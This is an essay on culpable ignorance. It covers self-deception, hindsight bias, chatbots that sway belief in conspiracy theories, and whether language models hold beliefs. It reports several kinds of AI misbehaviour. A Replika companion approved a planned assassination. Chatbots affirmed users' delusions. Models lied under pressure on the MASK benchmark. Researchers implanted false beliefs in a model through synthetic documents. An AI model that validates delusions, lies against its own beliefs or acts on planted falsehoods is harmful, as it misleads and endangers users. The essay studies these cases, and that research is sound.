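Susan Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, imagines an even more sheltered upbringing. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, a sadistic dictator. Educated at his father's side, he grows up to admire him and share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison or has them tortured on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he reflects on his desires, he approves of them. Wolf thinks he isn't responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. She calls the missing ability part of *sanity*, though JoJo has no mental illness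 in the ordinary sense. She thinks people's societies may also make them less than fully responsible, as with slave owners in the 1850s.

In *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994), Michele Moody-Adams argues that philosophers are too quick to excuse people in this way. In response to the suggestion that ancient Greek slave owners could not see that slavery was wrong, she argues that no culture makes it impossible to question its practices, and that people who benefit from a practice often prefer not to question it. She calls this *affected ignorance*, choosing not to know what one can and should know. For example, an executive who tells his staff to get results and not to tell him how doesn't know what they do, but his ignorance hardly excuses him.

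Moody-Adams is more convincing about whole societies than about JoJo. A Greek slave owner could hear his slaves complain and knew he would hate to be a slave himself. JoJo also hears his victims scream, but his father has taught him since infancy that their suffering doesn't matter. We need to know whether he ever had a doubt and avoided it, and Wolf's story suggests he never did. Volitionists would accept that as an excuse. Harman and Talbert would still blame him for the contempt he shows.

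### The shipowner deceives himself

Clifford's shipowner had no such upbringing, and nobody had tampered with his map. He had honest evidence about an old ship and talked himself out of it. On a widely discussed account by the philosopher Alfred Mele, a person deceives himself if four things are true:

1. The belief he acquires is false.
2. He treats the relevant evidence in a biased way because of what he wants.
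3. This biased treatment causes him to acquire the belief.
4. The evidence he has at the time supports the opposite belief better.

The shipowner meets all four conditions. He dwelt on the ship's safe voyages rather than its repairs. Mele's account doesn't require him to have intended to deceive himself. Doing so intentionally would be puzzling, because he would have had to know the truth to hide it from himself.

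But if self-deception is unintentional, people may also be harder to blame for it. Levy argued in 2004 that people who deceive themselves often can't tell that they are doing it, and so lack the control that responsibility requires. If the shipowner's wish to save money had made the hull look sound to him from the start, without his knowing, this would be a fair excuse. But he had doubts, and not ordering a survey to settle them was affected ignorance. He may not have been aware of his bias by the day the ship sailed, but he could have acted on his doubts earlier.

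*Epistemic Vices and Conspiracy Theories* (2018), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, suggests that some people believe conspiracy theories because they want to find meaning in events, which makes their belief partly wishful thinking. Perhaps Oliver finds a secret plan easier to bear than the thought that nineteen hijackers could do so much harm. Unlike the shipowner, though, he may never have had any doubts to suppress.

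### Arguing with a chatbot

If people like Oliver will not listen to evidence, giving them more should not change their minds. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it, and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo. For some of them, the researchers had instructed it to argue against the theory and answer the person's evidence. The others discussed an unrelated subject with it.

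Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average among those who had argued about it, and the effect was just as large two months later. It also appeared in people who said the theory was important to them. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. The effect is large for a short conversation, but a person who began at 80 would typically have ended at about 64 and still believed the theory. About a quarter of the believers fell below the midpoint of the scale.

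Follow-up studies help to explain why it worked. In 2025, Esther Boissin and colleagues found a similar effect when they told participants that they were talking to a human expert. In experiments that same year, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the chatbot lost most of its effect when they stopped it from using facts and evidence. A study that Costello and colleagues released in 2026 is less encouraging. When people were unsure about a theory, a chatbot arguing for it could raise their belief about as much as one arguing against it could lower it. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. The same researchers took part in all these studies, so independent replications would be stronger evidence.

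These results can make the earlier belief look either more or less blameworthy. The participants who changed their minds could evidently respond to reasons, as McHugh requires, so they don't have the deluded husband's excuse. But Levy could say that they had never had good evidence before. A general article on 9/11 may not mention the video that convinced someone, and few people have a patient friend who knows the answer to every objection. Once the participants got such answers, their beliefs became more sensible, which suggests that their sources had been the problem.

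Someone who is responsive to evidence loses one excuse but may still have others. As with the doctor who stopped reading journals, it matters how easily the person could have found the evidence. If the first page of an ordinary search would have answered Oliver's point about the steel, he should have known better. Someone who searched and found only clever forgeries has a much better excuse. The 2026 study supports that excuse, because people who can't easily tell a good case from a bad one will believe whichever they come across.

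The experiments don't clearly favour either Cassam or Levy. Character doesn't change in ten minutes, so people with intellectual vices can still learn. But the participants seem to have responded to facts about the theories, not just to who was speaking, which gives individual reasoning a larger role than Levy usually does.

### Delusions that grow in conversation

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a villain from *Star Wars*. He had spent weeks discussing his plan with "Sarai", a Replika chatbot companion. When he told it what he intended, it replied, "That's very wise." Doctors found that he was suffering from psychosis.

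Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, calls this a *distributed delusion*, which a person and a chatbot sustain between them. She draws on theories that thinking can extend beyond the brain. In an example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down addresses in a notebook that he always carries. They argue that the notebook is part of his memory. Osler thinks that the more a person uses and trusts a tool, and the more closely it fits him, the more it is part of his thinking. If Otto relied on a chatbot and it added an invented museum to his list of favourite places, he might come to "remember" visiting it.

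Chail's case is different because the false belief was his own. Osler thinks that he used Sarai to record and develop his plan, as he might have used a diary, and also treated it as a companion whose agreement could confirm his beliefs. A cult can offer the same confirmation, but he would have had to find one and be accepted. Osler adds that people often don't act on their delusions, and suggests that Sarai's approval may have helped lead Chail to act on his. She admits that this is speculative, and nobody can know what he would have done without that approval.

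Her most useful observation, which doesn't depend on any theory of where the mind ends, is that a chatbot adds almost no evidence when it builds on what you have told it about your own life. She imagines asking the chatbot Claude how to recover a fortune that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer, though it has no way of knowing whether there is a vault. A friend's agreement is evidence because she has some independent knowledge of the world. A chatbot's agreement can sound like evidence too. Most people could work out that it adds almost none if they stopped to think, but someone who is psychotic may be unable to.

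There are still few clinical reports. In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who, after long conversations with a chatbot, came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through it. The chatbot told her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, so the chatbot can't be the whole explanation. Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found a few dozen whose use of chatbots may have harmed them, often by making delusions worse. There may have been more, since doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, but records like these can't show whether chatbots caused the harm.

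The woman recovered in hospital with antipsychotic drugs. Three months later she had stopped taking them, gone back to the stimulants and to long conversations with chatbots, and become psychotic again. Like Tom with his first sleeping tablet, she could hardly have foreseen the first episode. She had a warning before the second, as Tom would have had before taking another tablet. But Tom would have been well when he made that decision. If her illness was already returning when she went back to the chatbot, she may no longer have been able to see why the warning applied to her.

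## How reliable are our judgements that someone should have known?

Psychologists use the term *hindsight bias* for the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. We know that the emigrant ship sank and that the doctor's patient died. The shipowner and the doctor didn't know this when they made their decisions, so the danger may look more obvious to us than it could have looked to them. It is also easy to say that the woman who went back to her chatbot had a clear warning, because we know that she became psychotic again.

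### Knowing the outcome

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few, but they were brave and used to fighting in the mountains. One group estimated how likely a British victory, a Gurkha victory and two kinds of stalemate had been. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that gave a different one of these outcomes as the true one, so the sentence was false for three of the four groups.

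Fischhoff did the same with a riot and two psychiatric cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who thought they knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than people who didn't. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The outcome people believed in also affected how relevant they found facts in the passage. For example, the British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. People who thought the British had won found this highly relevant, while those who thought the British had lost found it rather irrelevant.

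That result alone need not show a mistake, since an outcome can teach us about its causes. But Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they had not known the outcome, and the difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked another group to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, the difference was 8.7 points. Anyone who says "he should have known" has to make the same kind of guess about how things looked to someone else.

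FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the study and two failures. The successful replication, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people tried to set aside what they knew. One of the failed replications, from 2025, concluded that the original is hard to replicate. Other researchers have found the bias in surgeons, nurses and voters, so it would be rash to dismiss it, but the 10.8-point figure is not a reliable guide to its size elsewhere.

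### Before and after the flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight affects judgements of negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay someone to watch the bridge all winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to block the river. The watch would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage.

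The students applied a rule that the American judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss, failing to take the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

In this case, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10 per cent. Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before anything had happened. The others heard it at a trial, after the city had not hired the operator and a flood in the first winter had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only the information available when the city made its decision.

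At the planning meeting, 24 per cent of the students thought the operator was necessary, while at the trial 57 per cent thought the city should have hired one. The sample was small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points, but even 11 points would matter to a defendant. A small change in the estimated risk can change the verdict. If hindsight doubled the odds, as it roughly did in Fischhoff's experiment, a juror who would have put the risk at 6 per cent before the flood would put it at about 11 per cent afterwards and find the city negligent.

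Kamin and Rachlinski mention several weaknesses in their experiment. The students did not deliberate as a jury would, and nobody told them that the bakery had to prove its case. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, also encourages people to look for someone to blame. Some students may have first decided whether the city was liable and then picked a probability to match. The experiment also does not prove that the planning group was right, since people may underestimate a danger before it causes harm. But courts are supposed to judge the city by how the risk reasonably looked beforehand, and the trial group seems to have used a stricter standard.

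Some of the difference could be reasonable. Suppose a juror can't tell whether the yearly risk is 5 or 15 per cent, and thinks the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is 10 per cent. If she then learns that the river flooded in the first winter, she should become 75 per cent confident in the higher figure, because it makes such a flood three times as likely. Her overall estimate rises to 12.5 per cent. The flood is evidence about the river, but the city did not have that evidence beforehand.

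Outcomes can also be evidence about the quality of the decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, argues that courts have no consistent way of deciding when to treat them as such. If a lift falls a week after its inspection, we have some reason to suspect that the inspector skimped. In the Duluth experiment, though, the students heard the testimony about the risk themselves, so they had less need to infer the strength of the city's evidence from the flood.

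Real courts face the same difficulty. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed about 300 people. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) suggests that the court credited the group with more knowledge than they had. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists.

### Carelessness or bad luck?

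Hindsight bias is easy to confuse with *outcome bias*, which *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes as a tendency to assume that people who cause accidents have been careless. An experimenter has to vary carelessness and the result separately to find out how much people blame an agent for each.

Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, did this with a story from an earlier study. Cynthia is driving home with her brothers and drives through a large pile of leaves at the side of the road. In one ending she only runs over some sticks. In the other, two children were hiding in the leaves, and she kills them. In their first study, 343 people each read one of eight versions, which combined these two endings with four accounts of how she came to do it:

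- Her brother asks her to, and the story doesn't say how careful she is.
- Another car swerves at her, and she can't avoid the leaves without a crash.
- Her brother asks her to, and she forgets that children in the area often play in leaf piles.
- Her brother asks her to, and she does it even though she knows that children play there.

Participants rated how blameworthy and negligent Cynthia was from 0 to 10, and chose a punishment on a scale from nothing to more than ten years in jail. A second study, with 341 people, dropped the version in which she knows about the children.

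The outcome strongly affected how much punishment people wanted. When the first study's story did not say how careful Cynthia was, 75 per cent wanted her to spend at least a year in jail if the children died, while 86 per cent wanted no punishment if she hit sticks. Negligence mattered too. In the second study, when the children died, 83 per cent wanted to jail Cynthia if she had been negligent, compared with 18 per cent if she had swerved to avoid a crash. Nobody wanted to jail her when she was negligent but did no harm.

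Blame followed a different pattern. In the first study, the children's deaths raised the average punishment by more than five points on its scale but the average blame by less than one. The table gives each factor's *partial eta squared*, which is the proportion of the variation in ratings that the factor explains once the variation explained by the other factor is excluded.

| Judgement | How she came to drive through the leaves | Whether the children died |
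|---|---|---|
| Punishment, first study | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Blame, first study | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Punishment, second study | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Blame, second study | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Clifford thought that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The figures for blame fit this view, but those for punishment do not.

Nobes and Martin conclude that people blame Cynthia mainly for carelessness. The outcome had almost no effect on blame once the researchers controlled for how negligent each participant thought she was and how far she had caused the result. But participants also thought her more negligent when the children died, although her driving was the same. Nobes and Martin think studies by Markus Kneer and his colleagues help explain this. People in those studies thought an accident had been more likely when it turned out badly, and so thought the person who caused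 it more negligent. If that is right, hindsight still affects blame by changing how careless someone seems.

People also assumed negligence when they were not told how careful Cynthia was, and judged her about as negligent as when they were told that she had forgotten about the children. The evidence for this comes mostly from the first study, because the negligent version in the second study no longer mentioned that children played in the leaves, which made it more like the version that left out how careful she was.

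I think the results are less informative about "should have known" than the paper's title suggests. The Cynthia who was not negligent had no real choice about driving through the leaves, so she differs from the others in what she could do as well as in how careful she was. Much of the effect in the second column of the table comes from her. Comparing the Cynthia who forgot with the one who remembered is more relevant to what she should have known, and the first study found no clear difference in how much people blamed them. Volitionists would blame the Cynthia who remembered and probably excuse the one who forgot, so this result counts against volitionism as a description of how people judge, though it doesn't show that people are right to treat the two alike.

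### More control than we claim for ourselves

People who say "you should have known better" may also be wrong about how easily someone could have changed his mind. In seven studies reported in *People Judge Others to Have More Voluntary Control Over Beliefs*, Cusimano and Goodwin (2020) found that people think others are better able to change their beliefs voluntarily than they are to change their own. This was true whether the others were strangers or people close to them, and even when the others agreed with them.

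Dolan (2020), in *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs*, reports studies with more than 3,500 participants, on beliefs ranging from whether God exists to whether social media has been bad for dating. When people explained why they could not change their own belief, they tended to mention the evidence for it. When they judged someone else, they relied more on general ideas such as "Anyone can choose to believe anything".

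This matters when we judge someone like Oliver, who believes that government agents brought down the twin towers. A critic may think that Oliver could drop the theory if he wanted to, but would not claim that he himself could adopt it at will. The critic can feel his own evidence preventing him from changing his mind, and may forget that Oliver's bad evidence feels much the same to Oliver. A critic who forgets this is likely to blame Oliver too readily.

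The studies don't show which of the two judgements is correct. Cusimano told Dolan that other psychological research suggests people have as little control as they feel they have, but that the question is still open. We may also excuse ourselves too easily. The shipowner could have said that the ship's many safe voyages left him no choice but to believe she was safe, without noticing how carefully he had avoided evidence that she wasn't. Even if people overestimate voluntary control over beliefs, philosophers such as Hieronymi and McHugh don't think that blame for a belief requires such control.

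### Which charges should we doubt?

The experiments give us good reason to think that people are too quick to say that someone should have known, especially when the result was bad and they are judging someone else. But the experiments can't show that the charge is never true. Even Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment relies on there being a right way to judge the city, which is by how the risk looked beforehand. If nearly everyone at the planning meeting had wanted an operator, we could fairly say that the city should have hired one.

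We are most likely to be wrong that someone should have known when we have to guess how obvious the danger was. Alessandra, who forgot the dog in her van, had no reason to expect a delay at the school, and once we know that the dog was lying unconscious, it is hard to judge how easily she should have remembered it. We have less reason to doubt the charge against the shipowner, because he was worried about the ship before she sailed, and that would be true even if she had arrived safely. Taj admitted that he had known for years what drink and cocaine could do to him, so we don't have to infer from the attack that he had a warning.

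### Can people correct for hindsight?

Trying to ignore the outcome does little to reduce hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the bias by less than two points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Kamin and Rachlinski report that warning people about the bias, urging them to try harder and rewarding them for unbiased answers have not worked either.

Kamin and Rachlinski gave some of the students at the trial a stronger instruction. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always perfect and told them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. In this group 56 per cent found the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of those who heard only the ordinary instructions. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, but there was no sign of one. In earlier studies that did reduce the bias, people had to state reasons why something else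 might have happened. Kamin and Rachlinski therefore suggest that a verdict form could make jurors write down such reasons, though they did not test this.

A more radical remedy is to split the trial, so that jurors decide whether a precaution was reasonable before they learn what happened. This addresses the cause of the bias directly, but jurors know that people rarely go to court unless something has gone wrong, and it would be hard to hide the accident from them completely.

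Other remedies aim at harshness more generally. Nobes and Martin recommend finding out how careful the person was and saying so explicitly, even if all one can say is that there is no evidence of negligence. This is easy and sensible, though the outcome can affect how careful people think someone was. *Mental control and attributions of blame for negligent wrongdoing* reports that people judged negligent wrongdoers less harshly after being reminded of times when they themselves had forgotten things. That might help with Alessandra, but a reminder that also made people more lenient towards the shipowner would not have made their judgement of him more accurate.

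Outside a courtroom, we can often ask people who don't know the outcome. To judge the doctor who stopped reading her journals, we could give other doctors the patient's notes, leave out his death and ask what they would prescribe. If most of them said they would check his blood pressure first, we could be more confident that she should have done so. But the test depends on how well those doctors have kept up with their reading. If most had also stopped reading the journals, they would see nothing wrong with her prescription.

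## Can an AI system have a false belief, and evidence it failed to use?

When we ask whether the doctor should have checked her patient's blood pressure, we assume that she believed the drug was safe and that she could have read the journals. But the chatbot that invented a court case for a lawyer may have had no belief about the case at all. If it did have one, we still need to know whether it had any evidence that the case was invented, and whether that evidence could have changed its answer.

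### How a chatbot comes to invent a court case

Chatbots run on *language models*, programs that calculate how likely each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) is in a piece of text. In *pretraining*, developers feed a model a large collection of documents and adjust billions of numbers inside it until it predicts the documents well. In *post-training*, they adjust it further so that it answers questions, follows instructions and makes fewer false statements. To write an answer, the chatbot chooses a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

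Legal citations follow strict conventions, so a model that predicts them well can also produce a made-up one that looks exactly right. Unless the chatbot can search a legal database, nothing in this process checks whether the cited case exists.

How often models make such errors depends heavily on the task. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that, over about 40,000 answers from each of five models, the share of named software packages that don't exist ranged from 3.63 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. The best rate in an earlier study was 3.59 per cent, for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, so the best result had not improved. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models in artificial worlds where the right answer is always known, shows more progress. On its hardest tasks, the error rate was 17.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 17.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6,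 compared with 31.1 per cent for the older GPT-4o. These figures overstate everyday error, because the hardest tasks are defined as those on which at least five models did badly.

### What would count as believing something?

We credit the husband with a belief about his wife because he gives the same answer whenever anyone asks and acts on it. Researchers look for something similar in language models by checking whether a model gives the same answer however the question is worded, and whether it relies on that answer in tasks that don't mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 350°F should also use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven.

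Researchers can also examine a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. They can train a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier, to sort true sentences from false ones using only these numbers. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about what is true.

No single test is enough to show that a model has a belief. A probe might detect information that has no effect on what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore propose four criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Roughly, an internal state is belief-like if it is mostly right (accuracy), fits with other such states (coherence), works in the same way across different subjects (uniformity), and affects the output (use).

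According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), highly capable models now behave consistently enough that thinking of them as having beliefs helps predict what they will do, whereas this was not especially useful for early models. The paper accepts that a sceptic could agree with all its results and still deny that the models believe anything.

A sceptic about AI belief can say that a belief has to be *about* something, a property philosophers call intentionality. Models learn from text, and it isn't obvious that anything inside them is about the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a reply from Grindrod, who draws on Ruth Millikan's theory of language. On that theory, words are about the world when they serve their function by corresponding to how things are. Grindrod argues that a model's words meet this condition because the model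 produces them by using a correspondence between its internal states and the world. The paper answers that even if he is right, he has shown only that the words are about something. A railway timetable is about trains, but it has no beliefs about them. The paper finds no strong evidence that language models have intentionality of their own.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest version of the view that language models have beliefs. People say that a dog believes a visitor is a threat without assuming that its belief is just like a human's, and they could talk about language models' beliefs in the same way.

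We can study false outputs without settling this argument. We can say that a model believes a claim in a *thin* sense if it states the claim consistently and relies on it elsewhere. We can then ask whether a false output matches the model's other answers and whether better information would have changed it. But believing something in this sense doesn't show that the model can be at fault, since a lot of software is consistent.

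Even in the thin sense, many false outputs don't express a belief. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. A person who gave three different dates would be guessing and would not believe any of them.

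### When the information was never there

Kalai's birthday may never have appeared in the documents DeepSeek used to train the model, or may have appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically that a pretrained model will make mistakes about facts like this even if all its training documents are accurate.

They compare producing answers with judging them. Suppose we use the model as a judge, counting an answer as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. We test this judge on a mixture of half valid answers and half randomly chosen wrong ones. They prove that

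share of false outputs ≥ 2 × share of answers misjudged − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers to a question and E the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, V is 2, because "I don't know" also counts as valid, and E is 364. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and its training documents, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the judge gets 10 per cent of birthdays wrong and δ is negligible, at least 19 per cent of the birthdays the model produces will be false. The idea behind the formula is that if a wrong date looks as likely as the right one, a model that follows the probabilities will often produce the wrong one.

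A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can learn a person's birthday only by coming across it, because nothing else about the person reveals it. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training documents appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays. Their estimate uses Alan Turing's idea that when many items in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many more.

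A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know". Post-training could teach it to give that answer when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting ignorance. On the nine, a blind guess at a birthday scores better on average than "I don't know", because it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

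Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it must be and to penalise mistakes accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for a guess is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose t is 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). At 60 per cent confidence, a guess scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. At 80 per cent, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it does better to guess.

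In these cases the model resembles the guest whose orange juice someone had drugged, since neither had the information that would have corrected the mistake. But the guest had no sign that she was missing anything, while a model often has one in its own low probabilities. OpenAI found that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning its probabilities roughly matched how often it was right. The lawyer's chatbot might therefore have contained evidence that it was guesssing, even if it contained nothing about the case. That would make it more like the doctor, who didn't know about the new studies but knew she had stopped reading.

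The comparison also fails when the documents are wrong. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier theory defines a fact as whatever the documents contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would not be hallucinating under that definition if it repeated one of Wikipedia's errors. The 2025 paper separates errors from valid statements, but its main results assume that the training documents contain no errors. A model that repeats a common mistake has misleading evidence, like Levy's tourist with the altered map.

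### When the information was there and the answer was still wrong

Sometimes the evidence a model needs is in the question. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. It receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. V3 had the evidence but lacked a reliable way to use it, so its case is closer to the husband's than to the shipowner's.

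A model's wrong answer would be closer to neglect if the model could normally give the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases. They kept only questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them in a different setting. In one version, a child wants help with a big school project. In the other, Alice puts exam questions to Bob, who only needs to pass. When the model gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty, for example by the probability it assigned to the first token of the answer. They counted the model as certain if this measure was above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

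Between 10 and 40 per cent of these wrong answers were above the cut-off. For Mistral, a small model, the cut-off was a probability of 0.5, and about a fifth of the errors exceeded it. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. High-certainty errors also recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Of the trivia questions that produced one from Llama in either setting, 27 per cent did so in both, compared with under 4 per cent for random samples of its errors.

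The Alice and Bob results have another possible explanation. The prompt describes Bob as the less clever student and contains deliberate spelling mistakes, so the model may be writing what a mediocre student would say. This doesn't explain the errors in the child's version, where the prompt is just a request for help. All the models were fairly small, though, and the percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a model would mislead a real child.

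In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models contain more facts than their answers reveal. They put about 1,700 questions to each of three small models, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. They asked each question 1,000 times, collected the different answers, and added the correct one if the model had never given it. They then compared ways of ranking the answers. One used the probability that the model would produce each answer, another asked the model whether the answer was true, and a third used a probe on the model's activations. Each method's score was the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which it ranked the right answer higher.

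One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's model Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent. There were two right answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma's probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

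On average, the probe scored 40 per cent higher than the best method that relied on the model's outputs. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In about 9 per cent of the questions (7.2 per cent by a stricter count), the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

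Information that a probe can find inside a model may still be unavailable to the model, so finding it doesn't show that the model had the evidence and ignored it. The researchers had to train the probe on other questions whose answers they knew, and the model has no such probe of its own. Similarly, a scan can reveal a tumour to a radiologist when the patient has no idea it is there, and the tumour isn't evidence she failed to use just because it is inside her.

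In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried to trace how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, comes to answer a question or decline. They identified *features*, patterns of activation that seem to stand for particular ideas. Features they labelled "can't answer" are active by default and push the model towards an apology. When the question names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, doesn't trigger this suppression, so the model responds that it doesn't know which sport he plays.

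This arrangement can go wrong when the name is familiar but the fact isn't. When researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Some of the features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This suggests that the mistake came partly from treating a familiar name as a sign that the answer was known. People do something similar when they are sure they can name the capital of a country they have often heard of. The researchers often had to change the features much more than the features vary naturally, and they think they have found only part of the mechanism.

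Simhi's cases appear to resemble Rudy's forgetful surgeon, since a model that answers the plain question correctly every time seems able to get it right. But Rudy's account concerns agents who can have obligations to remember, and we would have to show that a model can have them. The shipowner is a worse match, since none of these experiments shows a model avoiding evidence because it wants something to be true.

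### When the output contradicts the belief

If the lawyer's chatbot normally said it knew of no such case, but invented one when he pressed it for a precedent, we would not call that a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with about 1,500 examples. Each includes a checkable claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement. Separately, the researchers ask about the claim three times neutrally, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If the statement under pressure contradicts that belief, it counts as a lie.

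*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure prompt, including ones that ask for made-up statistics, ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or test whether it stands by a false statement it made earlier.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list rates of lying for ten of them, from 26.6 per cent of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates don't describe today's systems. Evasive answers and cases where the model had no consistent belief didn't count as lies. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were, if anything, less honest.

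The design separates honesty from accuracy. A model that sincerely reports a false belief counts as inaccurate but honest, so making models better informed can't by itself improve their honesty score.

The contradictions may not all be lies. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends someone to accept, but they build that intention into the situations rather than check for it in each case. When a user asks for disinformation and the model writes it, the model seems more like an unscrupulous ghostwriter than a liar, since the user isn't deceived.

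The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its earlier statement had been honest. Its replies matched the researchers' verdicts in 83.6 per cent of cases. This supports the claim that the statements conflicted with the model's usual answers. It is weaker evidence about intention, because a model can compare an earlier statement with what it would say now without any memory of why it made that statement.

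"Should have known better" is the wrong complaint about these outputs, whatever we call them. If the model had the true belief, the complaint is that it knew better and gave a different answer.

### When someone put the falsehood in

Researchers can also cause a false belief on purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true and used another model to turn the description into 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

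For most of the 24 claims tested, the model treated the falsehood much like something it had learned in the usual way. It used the wrong temperature in practical tasks and in estimates that depend on it only indirectly, such as how much a bakery should budget for oven maintenance. Telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and that it should reason from first principles, only slightly reduced the effect. When a second model argued against the claim over four turns, the first usually kept defending it and tried to persuade the second. In a separate test with a reasoning model, more time to think made almost no difference.

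Simply asserting the claim in the prompt worked much less well. The model used the claim in practical tasks but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way of training a model to treat any claim inside a special tag as something it had learned. On some tests this worked nearly as well as training the model on documents about the particular claim, but on others it did worse.

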